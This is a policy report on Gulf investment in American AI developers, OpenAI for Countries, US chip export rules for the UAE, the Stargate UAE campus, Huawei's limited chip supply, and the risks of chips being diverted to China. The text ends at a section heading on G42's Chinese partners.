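In 2023 and 2024 Sam Altman tried to raise billions of dollars from investors in the Middle East and elsewhere to expand the supply of chips, energy and data centres, and met American officials to win their support. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Says US Allies Should Partner on AI to Compete With China* recalled this effort when reporting OpenAI's next idea, a "North American Compact for AI" that would help the United States and its neighbours share talent, finance and supply chains. OpenAI suggested that the compact could grow into a global network of American allies and partners, including countries in the Middle East. Gulf money would then come from members of an American-led coalition competing with China, which is easier to defend in Washington than a private search for Gulf investors.

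OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, offered governments specific terms for a partnership. OpenAI (2025) proposed to help a partner country build secure data centres, which would keep the country's data within its borders, and to provide its citizens with a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture. It promised to keep improving security as its models became more capable. It would also set up a national start-up fund, to which both OpenAI and the partner country would contribute.

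In return, OpenAI wants investment. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said that participating countries would help pay for infrastructure as part of a wider Stargate, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). In a later paper on the programme's security, OpenAI wrote that partner nations also commit to invest in expanding Stargate inside the United States.

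In the same paper, OpenAI stated three principles for the programme:

1. to extend and maintain "our technology leadership";
2. to build a broad international coalition to promote American-built "democratic AI";
3. to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America.

It is unclear whether "our" in the first principle means OpenAI's leadership or the country's. The third principle has the clearest consequence for a host government. OpenAI intends the best facilities to be elsewhere, however much the host spends, and the host's money helps to build them.

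The first agreement, for Stargate UAE, followed this pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes "dual investments", one in the Abu Dhabi cluster and one by the UAE in American Stargate sites.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that host countries still get control over what matters to them. "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering," he told a conference in Malaysia (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). He said this applied even to countries that cannot afford a multibillion-dollar data centre. Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, speaking on the same stage, made a more modest claim. He suggested that countries use open-source models for some government services when other options cost too much, and said this was "probably as sovereign as it will get".

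Fortune's *OpenAI’s Stargate plans to sell ‘democratic AI’ to the world* found that the launch offered much rhetoric and few details. OpenAI's definition of democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control, yet the programme's first partner was the UAE, which has no political parties or free press. OpenAI could answer that engagement gives it more influence over how the Emirati government uses AI than refusal would. That is possible, but it is an argument for dealing with an undemocratic government, which is not what the name "democratic AI" suggests.

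By January 2026 eleven countries had signed up, each with a different deal. In Norway and the UAE, OpenAI was working with other companies to build data centres. As the first customer, it was promising to rent much of the capacity, which helps a project's backers borrow money, though they still have to raise it themselves. The host country also faces the risk that OpenAI will change its plans, as it did when it paused its British project.

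OpenAI has since moved the programme towards cheaper offers, adding education, health, skills training, cybersecurity and disaster relief. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, has run the programme since December 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with Chile to train civil servants, encourage the use of AI in public administration and help local start-ups. The US Commerce Department's AI export programme supports the agreement.

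OpenAI for Countries partly meets this report's test for playing states against each other. OpenAI offers partners an alternative to "authoritarian" AI, an offer that would appeal much less to Washington if China had no AI to sell. After many countries had asked for their own Stargate, OpenAI also said it would pursue ten projects in the first phase, which may well make governments hurry. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI told any government it would lose its place to another, and a company with limited staff and chips has to limit how many projects it takes on.

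### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 over national security concerns, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*. A year later, Amodei told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment. He admitted that this would enrich "dictators", but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

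He also blamed competition. Other technology companies were making large deals in the Gulf, and the industry had not acted together to prevent this, so "we're now stuck with it as an individual company" (quoted in The American Bazaar). This is another prisoner's dilemma, but this time the developers are the players and the Gulf states benefit from their rivalry.

The argument is sound if the money helps a developer stay at the frontier, but a company could also use it to excuse anything a competitor did first. Amodei did set two limits: Anthropic would not build data centres in the region, and it would enforce its rules on how customers use its models. The ban on data centres is the more substantial limit, because a host government would have the chips on its territory rather than just a shareholder's claim on profits.

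The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) reports that MGX has since joined two Anthropic funding rounds, a $30 billion round in February 2026 and a $65 billion round in May that valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Also in May, Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies, "not authoritarian regimes", must lead in AI.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the investment made Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism look more like a cynical policy position than sincere conviction. He generally agrees with Anthropic about restricting chip exports to China but questions its motives. Anthropic declined to comment. Its position is less contradictory than Tokson suggests if the investor gets no votes, data centres or technical secrets, because American managers would still decide what to build and whom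 to supply. The public cannot check whether those conditions hold.

There is also some tension between two defences of the investment, that Anthropic needs the money and that MGX's stake is too small to matter. Both can be true because Anthropic's valuation is so high. At $965 billion, 1 per cent of the company costs almost $10 billion, so a fund can supply a useful amount of cash and get very few votes for it. For the same reason, its share of the votes is a poor measure of its influence.

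### State-linked investors in three developers

Humain's investment in xAI, the developer's best-documented tie to the Gulf, made up 15 per cent of a $20 billion funding round. After xAI's merger with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, Nairametrics expected Humain's holding to convert into SpaceX shares. A company owned by the Saudi state would then own part of a major American military contractor.

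The list below is incomplete because private companies do not have to publicly name all their shareholders. "Reported" means the details come from press accounts, some based on unnamed sources.

| Developer | Date | State-linked investor | Amount | Known governance rights | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Stargate) | January 2025 | MGX, Abu Dhabi | Not given | None known; the investment is in data centres | Announced |
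| OpenAI | March 2026 | MGX | Undisclosed part of $122 billion | None known | Reported |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | Emirati group including MGX | Up to $10 billion discussed; final sum undisclosed | None known | Reported |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | MGX | Undisclosed part of $30 billion | None known | Announced |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | MGX | Undisclosed part of $65 billion | None known | Reported |
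| xAI | February 2026 | Humain, Saudi Arabia | $3 billion | Significant minority shareholder; no board seat or veto known | Reported |

"None known" is weaker than "none". Large investors often get rights to information, or to buy shares in later rounds, through private side agreements.

### OpenAI's offer of a stake to Washington

While they raise money abroad, American developers try to stay on good terms with Washington. OpenAI consults the officials who control exports, and promises in its third principle that the best infrastructure will stay in America. In September 2026 it agreed to waive its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month for federal, state, local and tribal government agencies and to halve their usage charges, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*.

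In July 2026 the Financial Times reported, in an article carried by The Irish Times, that Altman had suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of OpenAI. Other leading American developers would hand over similar stakes. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth and pays dividends to its residents. Altman had discussed public ownership with Donald Trump and the commerce and Treasury secretaries, but people familiar with the talks called them "conceptual".

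The Next Web (2026) calculated that 5 per cent of OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at March's valuation. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, estimate that 5 per cent stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia would together be worth about $800 billion. OpenAI's stake would make up roughly a twentieth of that total at its March valuation, or about 8 per cent at its November valuation. None of the other companies had agreed to take part.

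OpenAI's stated reason was that everyone should share in the gains from AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had been pitching the idea privately for months. In April, OpenAI published a plan for a "public wealth fund". Hill and Menke liked the principle but thought the sum far too small. They estimated that if the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and the price rose by 10 per cent a year, the fund would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade and then be empty.

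The Financial Times described a more immediate motive: to clear political obstacles by giving the administration a financial interest in the company. This is plausible given the timing, since US scrutiny had recently held up new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that an investor in both companies called the proposal a "political move" to gain favour.

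OpenAI also had a reason to prefer its own plan to the alternative in Congress. In June Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed taking 50 per cent of the voting shares of American AI companies for a public fund, ten times Altman's figure, as Tom's Hardware noted. Altman's earlier lobbying shows he did not invent his plan in response to Sanders, but the Sanders bill may have made it more attractive to OpenAI.

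A government that owns part of a developer has a reason to regulate it leniently. If regulators delayed a model and OpenAI lost a tenth of its value, the public fund would lose about $4.3 billion, and voters who expected dividends might object. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compared government shareholding to a referee having a personal stake in the teams. Equal stakes in every leading developer would reduce the temptation to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but the government would still have an interest in all of them releasing models sooner.

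The proposal had not led to a public agreement by the end of November 2026. When asked about taking shares in the leading developers, Trump replied "I might. Maybe I could do that", but he ruled out nationalising them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic.

The government took almost 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel under an existing law on semiconductors, but a deal with AI developers would probably need an act of Congress, which is a serious obstacle. DeHaven expects the new Democratic majority to investigate the stakes that the administration already holds in 41 companies. This makes a quick deal between Altman and Trump less likely, but it need not rule out public ownership of AI, since Sanders votes with the Democrats and wants more of it.

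### Whether passive investors gain influence

A *passive investor* owns shares but has no board seat, veto or other say in how the company is run. If Gulf funds are passive, developers can argue that the money gives the funds no control. The main objection is that developers will need more money later, and those hoping to get it from the same funds have a reason to please them now, even if the funds have asked for nothing.

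In an invented example, a developer worth $1.25 trillion wants to raise $20 billion, and a state fund offers half. If the fund withdraws, the developer can find replacements only by cutting the price of all its new shares by 20 per cent. It would then have to issue shares worth $25 billion at the old price to raise $20 billion. The fund's participation is therefore worth $5 billion to the existing owners. They would be better off granting any request that costs them less than that, even though the fund would own only 0.8 per cent of the company.

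The easier it is for the developer to replace the fund, the less leverage the fund has, and if other investors would pay the full price, it has none. OpenAI's November round also drew Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank and several venture capital firms, which reduces its dependence on Abu Dhabi. MGX depends on developers too, because it raised close to $50 billion in 2026 to spend on AI and only a few companies build frontier models. But MGX has a good alternative to any one developer, because it already owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and could put its next billion into whichever treats it better.

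Before MGX invested in Anthropic, Amodei acknowledged in writing that Gulf investment would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over the company. He had an incentive to play down this risk, so his admission deserves weight as evidence that investment can give a government influence over a developer. But it was a prediction, and it does not show that MGX has used this power.

MGX is also hard to treat as an ordinary financial investor. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is Abu Dhabi's national security and intelligence chief and chairs G42 as well. When he decides whether to invest again, he may therefore care about surveillance technology, access to chips or diplomacy as much as about returns.

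The most suggestive events so far came in November 2026, when Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince and OpenAI signed several agreements there (*Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, The National, 2 November 2026). One will convert government rules into a form that OpenAI's models can use to check permit applications. Another, with the state investment company Mubadala, will use AI to analyse investments. OpenAI also agreed to a five-year partnership with Inception42, an AI services firm, to spread its tools through government, business and schools. By 6 November OpenAI had received the first payments from its new funding round, which the Emirati investors had joined.

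In these deals, Abu Dhabi may have got better terms as a customer because it was about to invest. OpenAI may equally have used the investment talks to win customers, or both sides may have found it convenient to settle everything in the same week. The prices and contracts are private, so it is impossible to tell from the timing which explanation is right. Nothing in the published terms shows OpenAI changing a safety rule or a decision about whom to supply at the UAE's request.

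A record of an investor's request and the developer's response would be better evidence of influence. It would also help to know the size of each state fund's holding, the text of any side agreements, and which requests developers refused. Without this information, outsiders can watch for changes in developers' public commitments. For example, if Anthropic dropped its ban on Gulf data centres shortly before a funding round in which MGX was hard to replace, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than MGX owning shares. A stock-market listing would give developers many more investors to turn to, but OpenAI has postponed its listing until at least 2027.

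## Washington's case for supplying partners before China does

The Gulf's data centres, unlike its shareholdings, depend on American export licences, and since 2025 the Trump administration has generally wanted to grant them. Its argument has three steps:

1. Partner countries will buy AI infrastructure from someone, so an American refusal sends their orders to China.
2. The first supplier gains lasting influence, because a country's engineers and companies build on the system they already have.
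3. Partners want American chips enough to pay for a licence with investment in the United States and promises about security.

David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, used the first step of this argument to defend the Gulf deals of 2025. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the second step in May of that year, when he told a Senate committee that whichever country's technology spread first would be hard to displace. Smith has a commercial interest in the argument because Microsoft sells cloud services, but switching is difficult. Programmers who have written software for Nvidia's chips must rewrite and test much of it before it runs well on Huawei's. American officials also remember that Huawei, which makes network equipment as well as China's leading AI chips, sold mobile networks around the world in the 2010s, and that Washington then spent years persuading governments to remove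 them.

The first and third steps are in tension, because a partner that can easily turn to China has little reason to accept American conditions. Both can hold if the Chinese offer is worth having but much worse than the American one. The partner would then buy from China if Washington refused to supply it, but would accept a demanding American licence if offered one. Washington can ask for more as the gap between the two offers widens.

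### From rationing chips to promoting them

The Biden administration also believed that partners wanted American chips, but it rationed them. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy at all. Everyone else, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Switzerland, faced limits.

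A country in the middle group could import chips equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s by the end of 2027. (The H100 is a 2022 model that analysts use as a unit of computing power.) The country could double this limit by signing an agreement with Washington on technology security, and companies that met American security standards could apply for larger allowances of their own.

These limits would have mattered for Stargate UAE. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research organisation's data centre directory, estimates that the first fifth of the cluster will hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, about five times the basic national limit. The UAE might still have built it under the larger allowances for companies, but Washington would have controlled the pace.

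Companies that sold chips and cloud services criticized the rule. Smith wrote in February 2025 that it would push countries in the middle group towards China. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected that the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

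On the same day, the bureau warned industry about the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models. The combination was shrewd because it made the American offer more generous and the Chinese one legally riskier, which left Huawei a weaker alternative for any government considering it.

The withdrawal changed less than the announcement suggested. Older rules still required a licence for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) points out. The bureau had also left part of the Diffusion Rule in the regulations. As late as July 2026, they still required a licence worldwide for the most advanced chips, though the bureau had chosen to enforce this only for certain countries and for companies headquartered in places such as China. A later administration might therefore be able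 to bring back wide controls by changing its enforcement policy, without writing a new rule.

In July 2025 Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order. Under the programme, groups of companies can propose complete packages for foreign buyers: chips and data centres, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health and education. In each proposal, the companies name the target countries and the federal help they need. If the Commerce Department selects the proposal, they can seek government loans, loan guarantees, equity investment or technical assistance. They must still comply with export controls.

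The programme lets Washington offer money as well as permission. It promotes American models alongside American chips, which matters because a foreign buyer can run Chinese models on Nvidia hardware. It also supports deals that don't involve a giant data centre, such as OpenAI's agreement with Chile.

### The terms of Stargate UAE

Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus on 15 May 2025, two days after Washington withdrew the Diffusion Rule. The campus is planned to have 5 gigawatts of data centres on about 26 square kilometres. Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt, and the rest is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

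G42 is building Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are the other partners. One of OpenAI's regional managers recalled in WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026) that the company had been talking to Emirati officials since 2023 about where it could find enough chips and energy. OpenAI's interest in Abu Dhabi therefore predates the Trump administration's policy.

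The cost of Stargate UAE is less clear than its size. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) applies that figure to the whole 5-gigawatt campus and reports that the estimate had risen by half since the spring of 2025. Later Reuters reporting applies $30 billion to the first gigawatt alone, which is much more plausible because Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one gigawatt at $37.9 billion.

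According to Epoch AI, G42 probably owns the chips that OpenAI uses. If so, G42 carries the risk that the chips lose value, and OpenAI gets computing power without buying the hardware. This arrangement fits the official terms. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) reserved the campus's computing power for American *hyperscalers* (the largest cloud companies) and other cloud providers that the two governments approve. An Emirati company could therefore own the chips without being free to choose who uses them.

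Ownership also determines whose allowance the chips count against. In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with 100,000 for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. Epoch AI cites reports of 100,000 chips a year for G42, Oracle or both.

The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42 and gave Saudi Arabia's Humain a similar approval. Just Security estimates that this would supply a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. At that rate, Stargate UAE would need about 70,000 chips for its first 200 megawatts and 350,000 for the full gigawatt, which would take three and a half years to supply under an allowance of 100,000 a year. The exact number depends on the model of chip, since newer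 ones use more power and do more work, but the November approval was too small for even the first phase.

Besides Emirati investment in American Stargate sites, Washington obtained a promise that the UAE would cut its AI ties with China, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times). *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), by lawyers at Crowell & Moring on Mondaq, describes the Emirati funding as "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. If matching means equal value, the UAE would have to invest about $38 billion in American sites for the first gigawatt, based on Epoch AI's cost estimate.

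There is some evidence that Washington used its leverage. The Commerce Department reportedly approved the November 2025 exports only after pressing the UAE to honour its investment pledges, and it attached what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The licences also limited remote access from China to data centres in the UAE. It is harder to say what the leverage produced, because neither government has published enough information for outsiders to compare Emirati spending on American data centres with spending in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department has cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, but that figure covers aviation, metals and energy as well as AI.

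### The 2026 easing for G42

By the summer of 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of chips, of unknown size, and Emirati leaders were complaining about the delay. On 10 July the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the group of countries that includes most NATO allies. The UAE is the only member of that group outside the multilateral export-control agreements, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*.

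For AI chips, the more important change was a list of approved buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now receive them in the UAE without a licence:

| Buyer | Terms |
|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed; the approval excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027; they must then have become American companies or apply to stay on the list |
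| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence needed; no expiry date |
| Other companies in the UAE | Licence needed, unless they apply for approval and receive it |

Anthropic, which has ruled out Gulf data centres, is not on the list. MGX is not on it either, but the department intends to look favourably on applications to export to MGX.

Just Security concluded that state-backed Emirati companies such as G42 could now buy millions of chips without the security conditions on earlier shipments. This is broadly right about G42, though its approval lasts only 270 days. It is too sweeping about the rest, because most Emirati companies, including state-owned ones, still need a licence. General bans on dangerous uses and users also still apply to everyone on the list.

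The deadline gives Washington a chance to set new terms. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American owners, which would bring it more firmly under US law. If the change of ownership doesn't happen in time, G42 has to apply again, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. But Washington will have less leverage by then if G42 has already imported most of the chips it needs, because it is much easier to refuse new shipments than to recover chips already delivered.

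*Just Security* also found no sign that the UAE made new security commitments or gave up anything further in its relations with China in exchange for the July change. Washington appears to have held on to the promises it obtained in 2025 and asked for little more. It also gave up a way to enforce them, because the earlier limits on Chinese remote access were conditions of licences that G42 no longer needs. The wider restriction on remote access that the administration announced in November 2026 may close part of this gap.

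In its notice, the department emphasises military cooperation, Emirati help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, trade, investment and the UAE's own export controls. It does not give competition with Chinese suppliers as a reason. Critics also point to the Trump family's business ties to G42's chairman. If the easing was mainly a reward for help against Iran, it may have been worthwhile, but the danger of losing the UAE to Huawei cannot justify it.

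### Whether the first 200 megawatts have opened

As of late November 2026, there were no reports that Stargate UAE had opened. When the partners announced the project, they promised that its first 200 megawatts would come online in 2026, using Nvidia's GB300 systems, according to The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. Kamel (2025) later reported a third-quarter target in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. By June 2026 the target had slipped to the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

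Part of this difference may be between finishing the buildings and switching on the chips. Greg Jasmin, an executive at Khazna, the Emirati company building the site, said in August that delivery had gone without hiccups. He said workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings within about a year of the announcement and were installing equipment inside. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that he still expected to hand over capacity to customers in 2026. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first phase as almost finished.

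Epoch AI's entry, updated on 18 November, lists current capacity as zero and projects the following:

| Date | Power for computing equipment | H100 equivalents | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 0 MW | 0 | $0 |
| December 2026 | 200 MW | 253,000 | $7.6 billion |
| January 2028 | 1,000 MW | 2,021,000 | $37.9 billion |

The zero is weaker evidence than the date of the update suggests, because Epoch's latest satellite image is from 16 November 2025. At that point the first two buildings were partly built and there was no clear sign of work on others. The December date is a projection from that image and from the progress of a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which had run more than a year late. Computing power grows faster than electricity in the table because Epoch expects later buildings to hold more efficient chips.

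Stargate UAE is therefore well past the announcement stage, but it has not yet shown that it can deliver computing power on time. The rest of the campus is less certain. After Iranian attacks on data centres in the region, officials began replacing the plan for a single 5-gigawatt site with one for a network of smaller sites across the country, according to Reuters' sources. G42 maintains that work is going as planned.

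### Could China supply the chips?

Huawei is the most likely Chinese supplier, and its output is small compared with Gulf plans. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and other estimates were higher. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double its output in 2025.

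The chips are also less powerful than Nvidia's. According to published specifications for 8-bit arithmetic, which is commonly used to run AI models, a 910C is about three-quarters as fast as an Nvidia H100, while an Nvidia GB300 chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. The table uses these ratios to put supply and demand on the same scale.

| Supply or demand | Number of chips | H100 equivalents |
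|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2025, Kessler's upper estimate | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| Huawei's planned 910C output in 2026, Bloomberg | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE, Epoch AI | Not given | 253,000 |
| All of Stargate UAE, Epoch AI | Not given | 2,021,000 |
| One year's chips for G42 and Humain at the rates they sought, Just Security | 300,000 | 750,000 |

The last row combines the 100,000 chips a year that G42 wanted with 200,000 a year for Humain, which hoped to receive 600,000 over three years, and counts every chip as equivalent to a GB300. Even if Huawei had met its 2026 plan and sent every 910C to Abu Dhabi, it would have supplied less than a quarter of Stargate UAE. Comparing raw computing power also overstates what Huawei can offer, because its systems use more electricity for the same work and have less mature software.

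Huawei has few AI chips to spare for export. Chinese developers want far more than they can get, and American controls limit what Nvidia may sell them. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published in December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much total AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026. McGuire favours strict export controls, but Huawei would have to produce several times what he estimates before it could replace Nvidia in the Gulf.

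Huawei's known attempts to export chips in 2025 were correspondingly modest. In May a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement within days. In July Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered older Ascend chips, in the low thousands, to possible buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Bloomberg also reported that Huawei had not completed a sale and that the UAE had shown no interest.

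These figures cover 2025 and plans for 2026, so they don't show what Huawei will be able to export in 2028. Beijing could also decide that a foreign showcase matters more than another data centre at home. A few thousand chips would be enough for a showcase. They could give Huawei's engineers experience and a customer to show to others, but they would not give the UAE one of the world's largest AI clusters.

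### Chinese models travel without Chinese chips

Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them on Nvidia hardware. Export licences for American chips do little to stop this, and it does not depend on how many chips Huawei can make. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, found in 2025 that Chinese developers' new open models had received 17 per cent of downloads over the past year, slightly more than American developers' 15.8 per cent. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person may download a model many times and never run it, but they show that foreign buyers already have a Chinese alternative.

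The UAE has relied on American hardware and a Chinese model for the same product. Cabral lists K2 Think, a reasoning model from a university in Abu Dhabi, among the country's successes in AI. The university built the first version, released in September 2025, on Alibaba's open Qwen model and ran it on chips from Cerebras, an American company.

This weakens the second step of Washington's argument. Selling a country chips makes it depend on the seller for replacements, repairs and software, but does not determine which models its companies and ministries use. If Washington cares mainly about whose models shape public services abroad, cheap access to good American models may achieve more than an extra 100,000 chips. The full packages of the American AI Exports Program address this better than chip sales alone, though buyers can still install Chinese models such as Qwen.

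### How the China argument changes the price

The argument that "China will do it otherwise" is useful to both the developer and the host. The developer wants a licence with few conditions so it can build sooner and more cheaply. The host wants the same licence and also wants to stay free to deal with China. Both benefit if Washington overestimates the chance that Huawei will step in.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that supplying a partner gains Washington 10 in sales and influence but loses it 30 through security risks. Strict conditions would cut that loss to 15. If Washington refuses and China supplies the partner instead, Washington loses 40.

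| Washington's choice | Result for Washington |
|---|---|
| Supply without conditions | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| Supply with conditions | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Refuse | −40 × the chance that China supplies |

Supplying with conditions is better than refusing if the chance is above 12.5 per cent, while supplying without conditions is better than refusing only if it is above 50 per cent. If the partner would accept the conditions, Washington should insist on them whatever the chance is.

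A developer or host that wants unconditional supply therefore has to persuade Washington both that China would probably supply the partner and that the partner would rather buy from China than accept the conditions. People who use the argument often prove or simply assert the first claim and take the second for granted.

G42's history counts against the second. In late 2023 it said it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, and it later gave up its investments in Chinese companies. In November 2025 it accepted chips with security and reporting conditions attached. It has repeatedly shown that it will make large concessions to get American technology.

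A host government may not need to threaten anything to gain leverage. When American officials warn in public that refusing to supply the Gulf will drive it to China, they show Gulf governments how much they fear losing them, which makes it harder to insist on conditions in private. *Just Security* expects Israel, Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states to seek the same treatment as the UAE. Saudi Arabia can then cite the UAE's terms as well as the option of buying from Huawei, and Washington will have trouble explaining why one partner deserves a stricter licence than another.

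The administration can fairly reply that a licence that takes a year to arrive can do as much damage as a refusal, because a host has to commit money and electricity long before the chips come. Fourteen months after the ceremony in Abu Dhabi, G42 had only its first batch of chips, and Washington could not have expected the Emiratis to wait forever. But a fixed deadline for decisions would have dealt with the delay while keeping the conditions. The July rule already sets a 30-day deadline for decisions on companies' applications to join the approved list.

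The warning about China is most credible when a country needs only a few thousand chips, which Huawei could spare, rather than hundreds of thousands. It is also credible when Washington refuses or takes years to answer, since a poor Chinese system is better than none. A country that mainly wants to use AI, not train frontier models, can already run a Chinese open model on a modest number of chips from almost any supplier. Many poorer countries are in this position and have far less to offer Washington in return than the UAE.

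Even then, a host that Washington disappoints may have alternatives other than China. MGX recently expanded its investment in a data centre near Paris whose main customer is Mistral, the French AI developer. A disappointed host might also invest in Europe, rent capacity from an American cloud company in another country, or build less. The United States would lose some business in each case, but China would not gain the influence that supporters of the argument fear.

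## The case that the Gulf deals endanger security

Critics of the Gulf deals argue that American chips in Abu Dhabi could help China even if Huawei never sells a chip there. A Chinese company could rent the chips over the internet, or a spy could copy a model running on them. Critics also object to building costly infrastructure within range of Iranian missiles and to giving a host government leverage over it. Another objection is that G42's royal owner has reportedly put money into the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. The evidence for these risks is uneven. Iran has hit data centres in the Gulf, but concern about G42's ties to China rests mostly on the company's past partners and on intelligence that is not public.

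### How chips could end up working for China

The simplest form of diversion is smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston businessman and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, some of them to China. Prosecutors said others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Because smugglers don't report their sales, estimates of the total vary widely. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

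Chips would be hard to steal from Stargate UAE. David Sacks pointed out in 2025 that the newest Nvidia systems are two-tonne racks and that an inspector can walk into a data centre and count them. Timing a chip's reply to a signal from a trusted server nearby can also help to prove where the chip is. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and a smuggler cannot make the signal go faster. Delaying the reply would only make the chip seem farther away. If a reply reaches a server in Abu Dhabi within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in China.

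Nvidia has built software that works this way, though Reuters reported in December 2025 that customers could choose whether to install it. The check also fails if someone extracts a chip's secret identifying key and puts the key on another machine near the server. Its main limitation is that it shows where a chip is but not who is using it.

Remote access is therefore the more serious concern for a large, well-guarded site. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives, rented about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips and trained AI models there. It later reported that a Shanghai company had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. In both cases the chips stayed where they were supposed to be, so a location check would have found nothing wrong.

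Checking customers' identities is the usual safeguard against this, and American operators on site strengthen it. A company such as Oracle controls the accounts on its cloud, can see unusually large jobs and faces penalties under US law if it ignores them. But a Chinese customer can rent through a subsidiary or a front company in a third country. American operators also don't police the chips that G42 runs itself. Since July 2026, G42 has also been free of the licence limits on Chinese remote access, as Just Security points out, though the November restriction may restore some of them.

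Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told ABC News in *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment* that China could use these chips at scale for cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The scale matters because renting 300 servers might help a Chinese company train one model but would not close a national shortage of computing power.

### G42's Chinese partners and its promises to Microsoft

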